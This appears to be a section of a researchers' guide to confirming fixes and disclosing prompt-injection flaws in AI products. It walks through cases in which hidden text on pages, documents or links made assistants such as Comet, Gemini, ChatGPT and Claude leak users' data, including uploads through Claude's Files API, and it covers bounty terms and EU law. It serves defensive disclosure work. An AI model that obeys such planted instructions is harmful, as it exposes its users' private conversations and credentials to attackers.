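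For a hosted service, the nearest equivalent is a range of dates, from the last day the attack worked to the first day it failed. Customers can use these dates to decide which logs to search, though the end of the range is uncertain if the company releases the fix gradually.

The researcher should then ask the company what it changed, in which products, and whether all users have the change. A specific answer is more useful than a promise of improved safeguards because the researcher can test it. OpenAI gave Tenable two things to test when it described its link filter and automatic submission, but it didn't say whether the attack should now be impossible. For a hosted service, the company's answer may be the only evidence of why an attack stopped working.

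Finally, the researcher should test again later. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a flaw in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Hidden text on a web page could make Comet's assistant read the user's email and help an attacker take over their Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and their tests went as follows:

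| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that Perplexity has patched the flaw |
| 20 August | Brave publishes its findings |
| After publication | Brave finds that Perplexity still hasn't fully mitigated this kind of attack and reports it again |

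Brave had tested twice after the first fix and still published a result that was too favourable. Chaikin and Sahib don't say whether the original attack had started working again or they had found a variant. A later test can reveal either, so repeating the tests is worthwhile after a company changes its model or adds the same feature to another product. The company can change a hosted service at any time, whereas an installed version stays the same until its next update, except for any part that runs on the company's servers.

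### What a run of failures can prove

Rehberger's attack on Claude's Files API, described below, worked on the first try. It then failed for a long time, until Rehberger rewrote it. Someone who started testing after that first success could easily have concluded there was no flaw.

Suppose an attack works 20% of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If nine researchers each try it ten times, at least one of them will probably see only failures, even if the company hasn't changed anything.

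After a run of failures, researchers can calculate how high an attack's true success rate could still be. If the attack works with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest rate still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence. For 30 attempts, this is about 9.5%, since at any higher rate 30 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger numbers of attempts, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer.

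| Attempts, all of which failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A researcher needs far fewer attempts to show that something has changed. If an attack used to work 60% of the time, four failures in a row are fairly good evidence that its success rate has fallen, because at the old rate this would happen less than 3% of the time. But four failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 50%. If the attack used to work 20% of the time, the researcher would need 14 failures in a row to show a change at the same 95% standard. Researchers should therefore measure an attack's success rate before reporting it, while they still can.

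These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but it is easy to break that assumption by accident. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT kept copies of web pages it had opened and could answer later questions without visiting them again. Thirty requests about the same page might therefore amount to little more than one test.

The results also apply only to the attack that the researcher tried, so a low success rate on a benchmark is weak evidence that other kinds of attack will fail. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, which made Claude send out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions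 came from Claude's own user, so little marked them as an attack.

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty if the fix is in ordinary code. Suppose a company says that its sandbox now blocks connections to strangers' servers. A researcher who can run commands in the sandbox can attempt a connection directly, without having to persuade the model to do it. If the connection goes through even once, the block has failed. If it fails a few times, the same connection will probably keep failing, though other kinds of connection need their own tests. With a hosted assistant, the researcher may have to ask the model to make the connection, and if the model refuses, the block remains untested.

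### Two Tenable advisories from 2025

Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a prompt injection that could make Gemini send a user's saved information and location to an attacker while opening a web page. Google had already restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but those restrictions didn't cover Gemini's browsing tool.

Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, and Google classified it as an abuse risk the next day. Google paid a bounty on 12 June, before it had fixed the flaw, and was still working on mitigations on 17 June. On 18 June Google said the flaw was fixed, and the next day Tenable confirmed that it could no longer reproduce the attack.

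Google's and Tenable's accounts agree, which is good evidence that the attack had stopped working. Tenable doesn't say how many times it tried the attack or whether it tried variants. It says the fix prevents leaks through browsing, so Gemini might still follow a hidden instruction but shouldn't be able to send the data out this way. The advisory still lists the flaw as fixed and doesn't record any later test. This evidence shows at most that Google had fixed this leak by 19 June 2025, and a new test would be needed to show whether it is still fixed.

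The other advisory, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, concerns OpenAI's filter for links and images. Tenable found that the filter trusted a search engine's addresses even when they redirected users to arbitrary websites. Tenable reported this on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the same day. On 3 January 2025, OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked for an update five times by 4 March and records no reply. It published the advisory with the statement "A solution has yet to be deployed."

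Rehberger reported ways around the filter in October 2024, and writes in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that OpenAI still hadn't fixed some of them.

The advisory still lists the flaw as unresolved, but Tenable hasn't updated the page, so the flaw may have been fixed since. It still existed months after the advisory, in November 2025, when Tenable described it again and demonstrated attacks that used it against ChatGPT 5. In January 2026, OpenAI explained its protection against this type of leak in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the system tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, then either blocks the request or asks the user to approve it. This could stop Tenable's attack from leaking data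 even if the filter still trusted the search engine's addresses.

Embrace The Red suggests that limited leaks may still be possible, but had not tested the feature recently. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT automatically loading images and displaying working links from pages it had summarised, which an attacker could use for phishing. But these images and links came from the attacker's page, so the attack doesn't show whether private data could still leak by Tenable's route.

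OpenAI has added a mitigation for this type of leak, but it is unknown whether Tenable's particular attack still works. Readers would be too sure that the flaw was open if they saw only the advisory, and might be too sure that it was closed if they saw only OpenAI's posts.

### The Files API and the "Claudy Day" chain

When Claude runs code for a user, a filter limits which internet addresses the code can contact. In 2025 the default list of allowed addresses included Anthropic's own API, which lets customers upload files to their Anthropic accounts through its Files API. Rehberger found that hidden text in a document could make Claude upload the user's private conversations to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the address belonged to Anthropic.

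According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October 2025, and the report was closed an hour later as an out-of-scope model safety issue. Rehberger argued that it was a security vulnerability in the default network settings. By 30 October, Anthropic had agreed that such leaks were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error, but this reversal did not fix the leak.

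The same route then appeared in three more published attacks:

| Published | Product | How the hidden instructions reached Claude | Company's response around publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude.ai | A document | Closed the report as out of scope, then agreed within days that it was in scope |
| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | A file the user had uploaded | Was updating Cowork's virtual machine |
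| March 2026 | Claude.ai | A link that filled the chat box with partly invisible text | Had fixed the invisible text and was working on the rest |
| July 2026 | Claude Desktop | A link that opened the app and sent the prompt automatically | Had fixed the automatic sending |

Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer. Two days after its release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack in Cowork and described the original flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". Anthropic had warned users that this early version carried unusual risks and advised them to watch for suspicious actions. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic was also updating the virtual machine, the sealed-off environment where Cowork runs code.

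In May 2026, Anthropic explained the fix. A program inside Cowork's virtual machine now checks each API request and lets it through only if it carries that machine's own session token, so an upload to an attacker's account fails. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in October. The explanation is specific enough for a researcher to test, but it covers only Cowork. Claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, so this program wouldn't protect it.

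*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), written for the company Oasis Security, describes how the March attack combined this leak with two other weaknesses. An attacker could place an advert that showed a genuine claude.com address, because the site would forward visitors to any other address. The advert led to a Claude chat with a prompt already filled in, part of which the user couldn't see. When the user pressed Enter, Claude followed the hidden part and uploaded private conversations through the Files API.

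Anthropic fixed the invisible text first, which stopped the attack as Luz had demonstrated it. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* (2026) identifies the forwarding and the Files API as the two weaknesses that remained. An attacker could still have tried to reach the Files API with a document, as Rehberger had, or used the forwarding to send people from a real claude.com address to a fake login page.

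Which weakness a company repairs first affects how many attacks still work. If attackers have three ways to get hidden instructions to Claude and one way to get data out, closing the way out stops all three attacks from leaking data, while closing one way in leaves the other two working. The hidden instructions could still do other harm, such as changing Claude's answers, and attackers might find another way out. Embrace The Red warned that other addresses on the default list might allow similar leaks.

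The July attack reused most of the March one. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a link that opened Claude Desktop and sent the attacker's prompt without waiting for the user. Another researcher had already reported this, so Oasis's report was a duplicate. Anthropic changed the app to require the user to press send, and Oasis's *PromptFiction* lists 1.1.2321 as the first version without the flaw. Anthropic had also dealt with the forwarding by then.

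Oasis Security doesn't say whether the Files API route was still open in July. Its account describes the route in the present tense, but it probably ran its tests before then. Anthropic's release notes list version 1.14271.0 on 18 June, and the numbering suggests that the fixed version came out earlier. The public evidence indicates that Anthropic has closed the route in Cowork, but doesn't show whether it is still open in Claude.ai or in ordinary Claude Desktop chats.

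Removing a feature can leave a similar gap. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how a malicious browser extension could run code on someone's computer through Claude Dispatch, which passes tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, which will end attacks through it. Weizman argues that other features are still designed to let a website direct an agent on the user's machine, so each needs its own test.

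### From evidence to a conclusion

In the table below, "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't support any of the other three conclusions.

| What an outsider can observe | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The attack works on the old version but not the new one, variants fail too, and the code change removes the cause | Fixed from that version on |
| A hosted service's owner explains the change, and the attack and its variants fail in enough attempts | Fixed on the date of the test, as far as outsiders can tell |
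| The attack works less often, or hidden instructions still work but can do less harm | Mitigated |
| The original attack fails but a close variant works | Mitigated at most |
| The company confirms the risk and says it will leave it in place | Accepted |
| The attack still works and the company hasn't explained its plans | Not fixed; unknown whether accepted |
| The only evidence is a Resolved label, a few failed attempts or an old advisory | Unknown |

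## Deadlines, confidentiality and the decision to publish

If the company had closed Ines's report as Not Applicable even though her attack still worked, she could have appealed, asked the platform to mediate, reported the flaw to an outside coordinator, or published it.

An appeal is the natural first step because it takes little effort and reveals nothing to attackers. It works best when it addresses the company's reason for closing the report. For example, Rehberger argued that the Files API leak came from Claude's default network settings, and Anthropic changed its mind within five days. If the company doesn't reply, a mediator from the platform may get the report to someone else at the company.

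A coordinator such as CERT/CC is more independent, though it doesn't take every case. It can contact the company and bring in other companies with the same flaw, which would have suited OX Security's findings about MCP. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, so a company can't prevent publication by ignoring the report.

Ines can also tell the company when she plans to publish. Anthropic asks researchers to include any such plans in their reports, so she could write "I plan to publish on 1 June". It forbids them to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, which rules out "pay me or I'll publish".

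### What researchers agree to keep secret

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for different degrees of secrecy, and neither sets itself a deadline for releasing the researcher from it.

| Terms | What the researcher should keep secret | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CVE policy, November 2025 | Details of the flaw, while OpenAI works on a fix | OpenAI has a fix or sufficient mitigation and agrees a date |
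| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 | Details of the flaw and the fact that it exists | Anthropic gives written confirmation |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, as of May 2026 | Jailbreaks, test questions and details of the safeguards | Anthropic gives express consent, even for jailbreaks it has resolved |

Google and Microsoft have traditionally based how long a flaw stays secret on when it is fixed. Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, and usually won't pay those who give none. Microsoft's bounty terms have long required researchers to keep a flaw secret until Microsoft fixes it, and to withhold working attack code for another 30 days.

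It is often unclear whether these terms still apply after a company closes a report as invalid. OpenAI asks for secrecy "while we are working on a fix", which no longer clearly applies if it has decided there is nothing to fix. However, OpenAI also refers researchers to its bounty's detailed rules, which may be stricter, so someone who reported through Bugcrowd should check those too.

Anthropic's disclosure rule makes no exception for closed reports. It covers "a discovered vulnerability", so a researcher could argue that it no longer applies once Anthropic has decided that no vulnerability exists. Anthropic could answer that the researcher still believes there is one and has not received written confirmation. On that reading the researcher might never be allowed to publish, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it fully supports the right to publish and only wants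 to coordinate timing. The first reading is more sensible, but Anthropic decides at its sole discretion whether a researcher has acted in good faith, so the researcher bears the risk of misreading the rule. HackerOne's own standards don't help much, since they extend a company's ban on disclosure to closed reports.

Anthropic's rule also forbids telling "a third party", which, read literally, would stop a researcher from taking an unconfirmed flaw to CERT/CC. The safest course is to write to the company, note that the company has closed the report, give a publication date and ask whether it objects. Anthropic didn't object when OX Security planned to publish.

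The jailbreak bounty is much stricter, because Anthropic makes participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but little else. This secrecy is defensible when a jailbreak helps people make biological weapons, since it might work on another company's model after Anthropic has blocked it. However, it also means that outsiders hear about these failures only if Anthropic agrees.

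### Protection from legal action

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic offers one to people who have followed its disclosure policy in good faith, and Anthropic alone decides whether they have. A researcher who publishes too early might therefore lose both a bounty and this legal protection.

Research into a flaw can be protected even if the flaw is outside a bounty's scope. In July 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, although it didn't accept reports of them through Bugcrowd or normally pay for those reports.

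HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, to waive some restrictions in their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim against them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious limit for research on agents. The Comment and Control attack, for example, involved GitHub's service and agents from Anthropic and Google, so a promise from one of the three companies would have covered only part of the work.

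American state laws don't fill this gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, and all ten place duties on large developers. None creates an offence for researchers or gives a safe harbour to those who use an advanced model in authorised security work. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will make their models refuse more requests from legitimate testers, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests approved by the system's owner.

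### Arguments for and against publishing an unfixed flaw

The best reason to publish is that it may help users protect themselves. After PromptArmor described the leak in OpenAI's log viewer, developers could avoid opening suspicious logs, and OpenAI confirmed the flaw, which Bugcrowd had rejected.

The best reason not to publish is that attackers will read about the vulnerability too. Many users won't see the warning, and users of a hosted service may only be able to protect themselves by no longer using it. The researcher may also be wrong and alarm people about a leak that never happened, as in the case of the stray transcription answers.

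Whether publishing a flaw helps users depends heavily on how the company responds. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 0.2% chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw independently, and that the company would take 180 days to fix it if nobody published. If the researcher stays silent, users will on average spend about 29 of those days exposed to an attacker who knows about the flaw. If the researcher publishes, attackers will know immediately, but the publicity might get the flaw fixed in ten days, so users would be exposed for ten days instead of 29.

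Now suppose the company won't fix the flaw. Over a year, users would be exposed for about 106 days on average if the researcher stayed silent and for all 365 if the researcher published. Even if half the users read the warning and turned the feature off, the average after publication would be about 183 days. Publishing would then reduce exposure only if the daily chance of an attacker finding the flaw were at least a little over 0.4%. The example also leaves out that a published attack will probably attract more attackers than one found in private.

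A company's refusal to fix a flaw strengthens the case for telling users that the flaw exists and how to avoid it, because no fix will protect them. The refusal doesn't by itself justify publishing every detail, and a researcher can often warn users without giving the steps of the attack. With prompt injection, though, a skilled attacker may be able to work out the attack from the name of the vulnerable feature.

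It is hard to measure how often publicity speeds up a fix. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), companies had fixed all five that the firm had publicly identified, but many of those it had reported only privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have helped, or Alt Security may have waited for fixes before naming the five.

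A company that has called a behaviour harmless or intended has little basis for objecting when someone describes it publicly. But if the company was wrong, publication will harm its users, so a researcher should first try once more to reach someone who understands the product.

### Bargury's argument about prompt injection

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, thinks private reporting makes little sense for most prompt injections. Bargury (2025) argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that nobody can fix prompt injection as a class. If a company blocks one hostile prompt, another will work, often on the same day. Calling the blocked prompt "fixed" makes users feel safer than they are, and keeping it secret hides the risk they have taken on.

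Bargury would treat hostile prompts like malware. Researchers who find a new virus share its hash so that others can recognise it. They don't report it privately to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows, because any general-purpose computer can run harmful programs. Bargury likewise thinks that a successful prompt injection demonstrates how much power a company has chosen to give its agent, and that customers need to see such demonstrations before they can decide whether that much power is wise.

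The strongest reply is that an attack usually has a part the company can fix, even if the model will always be open to manipulation. EchoLeak used a prompt injection, but Microsoft could stop it from sending data out of Copilot. Anthropic could close the Files API route in Cowork without training Claude to ignore every hostile document. Publishing these attacks immediately would have exposed users to harm that the companies could prevent. Bargury accepts much of this reply, agreeing that disclosure helps when a flaw can be fixed and that private reports should address an agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt.

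The remaining, narrower disagreement is about prompts that exploit no particular weakness in the product around the model. The comparison with malware is weaker for these prompts. Antivirus software can use a shared hash to block a virus, but users of a hosted assistant can't install a filter for hostile prompts, and a small change of wording would defeat a hash anyway. The company can still use the prompts, as OpenAI does when it trains its Atlas agent on successful attacks, which may make similar attacks less likely to work. Giving the company a few weeks of private warning therefore has some value even without a complete fix.

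Bargury is right that this doesn't justify indefinite secrecy. If a specific change to the product would stop the harm, it makes sense for the researcher to give the company time to make that change. If no specific change would, the researcher has no reason to wait once the company has had a chance to train on the example, and customers should hear about the risk.

### The terms AI companies set for others

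When Anthropic and OpenAI find flaws in other people's software, they give themselves more freedom to publish than they give researchers who report flaws to them.

Since its policy began, Anthropic has aimed to publish such flaws after 90 days. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will shorten this period for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic now thinks the old deadlines were based on two wrong assumptions: that people write fixes at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. It says that AI models help to write fixes and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

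| | Reports the company receives | Reports the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: deadline | None; the researcher waits for written confirmation | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for critical and high severity and 45 for the rest |
| Anthropic: no reply | Promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but sets out no next step if it doesn't | From January 2027, aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
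| OpenAI: deadline | None | None |
| OpenAI: publishing without consent | Asks researchers not to publish while it works on a fix | May publish if the owner is unresponsive or hasn't acted diligently, among other reasons |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows longer or shorter deadlines in some cases. A maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) can get 14 more days if a fix is progressing, and Anthropic may also adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline drops to seven days. After a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days (down from 45) before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install the patch.

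The policy doesn't generally cover reports made to Anthropic. If it did, Rehberger's report of 25 October 2025 about the Files API would have reached the 90-day deadline on 23 January 2026. In March, Luz could still show an attack that used the same route in Claude.ai. Anthropic might reply that flaws involving prompt injection are unusually complex and would qualify for an extension. That defence is plausible for prompt injection itself, but weaker for a network rule that let uploads go to a stranger's account. Anthropic also controls its own servers, so it doesn't have to wait for users to install a patch.

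OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline for disclosure. OpenAI usually waits for the owner's consent, but it may disclose without it, for instance if the two sides disagree materially about severity or patching. It may also report the flaw to a coordinator such as a national computer emergency team. It generally doesn't take part in bug bounties, so it avoids the secrecy terms that often come with them. By these standards, PromptArmor's decision to publish the log viewer flaw looks reasonable, since it had tried to report the flaw privately first.

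Companies have some reason to be more cautious about the reports they receive, since most are probably invalid and a deadline for every one would waste staff time. But a company could apply a deadline only to flaws it has confirmed, and release the researcher from secrecy whenever it closes a report as invalid. Neither change would require it to trust strangers more than it does now.

Anthropic has also been slow to follow its own deadlines. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, ten undisclosed findings were past the 90-day mark in June 2026. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after their deadline and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extra time probably helps overworked volunteers, but it makes the stated deadline a poor guide to when users will learn about a flaw.

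### Reading Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's ledger of hash commitments is part of a dashboard, which gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
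| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings. Many reports were recent, so they may still fix more. Users are protected only if they install the patches.

Anthropic gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376), counting duplicates and "won't fix" findings as true positives. Anthropic explains that the outside firms judge only whether a bug is real, and that it learns later what maintainers plan to do. This is a fair way to measure whether Claude describes real bugs, but it is a much more generous standard than outsiders face when they report to Anthropic. Their duplicates earn nothing, and a real behaviour that the company won't change may be closed as Informative.

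The rate also leaves out the 3,225 findings that went directly to maintainers, which may contain more mistakes. The maintainer of curl examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Reports to one project aren't enough to judge the accuracy of the rest, but they show how much checking a maintainer may have to do.

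VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in the ledger. Another 4,866 entries were marked only as reported. The two groups add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reported findings, so the other 412 patches are probably among the entries marked as reported.

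The ledger probably shows fewer fixes than the dashboard because an entry is labeled "fixed" only when Anthropic reveals the finding. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap two months earlier, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 fixed findings. Garrity could sort those 202 into 113 projects, which suggests they had already been revealed, since an entry shows its project only after the disclosure window closes, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

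Anthropic's normal 45-day wait after a patch doesn't fully explain the gap. With that wait, nearly all of the 421 patched findings should have been public by the end of October, but the ledger had gained only 15 fixed entries. Anthropic must have been slow to reveal findings or to update their labels. So 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, while 217 is closer to the number outsiders can check.

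VulnCheck also compares its 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which it calls "reported". Most of those are candidates that Anthropic has never sent to anyone, so no maintainer has had a chance to fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) similarly objects that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a reading the figures don't support. It adds that the dashboard covers only open-source software and so leaves out whatever Anthropic's partners find and quietly patch in their own products.

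Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish comparable figures for the reports it receives about its own products. Google has come closest, by publishing figures for the first year of its generative AI rewards. An AI company could publish how many reports it received, how many it closed under each label, how many flaws it fixed and how long the fixes took, without describing any unfixed flaw. Outsiders could then judge whether cases like PromptArmor's are rare.

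### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will turn some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. It covers "products with digital elements", which include software as well as devices. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and its duties start in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. These duties apply to products already on the market.

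A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the act's reporting duties, because they require reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Companies would therefore not have had to report most of the disputed cases described here unless they also knew of real attacks. Researchers may voluntarily report a flaw to a national incident response team or ENISA, so they have another option when a company closes their report.

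Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to maintain a policy on coordinated disclosure, provide a contact address for reports, and deal with vulnerabilities without delay. After releasing a security update, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, the affected products, its severity and the remedy. They may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update. A fix that is never disclosed, like the one Guan complained about in Claude Code's sandbox, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The act doesn't require a company to agree with a researcher that a behaviour is a vulnerability, or give researchers a safe harbour.

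The act covers hosted AI only partially. It applies to a manufacturer's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed, or is responsible for, the software on them. A coding assistant installed on a laptop is a product, and the company's servers that run its model would probably count as part of it. A chatbot used only through a website is probably not covered, but offering it as a phone app too could bring some of the same servers under the act. Other EU rules, chiefly the NIS2 Directive, cover many cloud services, but they focus on managing risk and reporting significant incidents, so they don't require a public notice for each flaw that a company fixes on its own servers.
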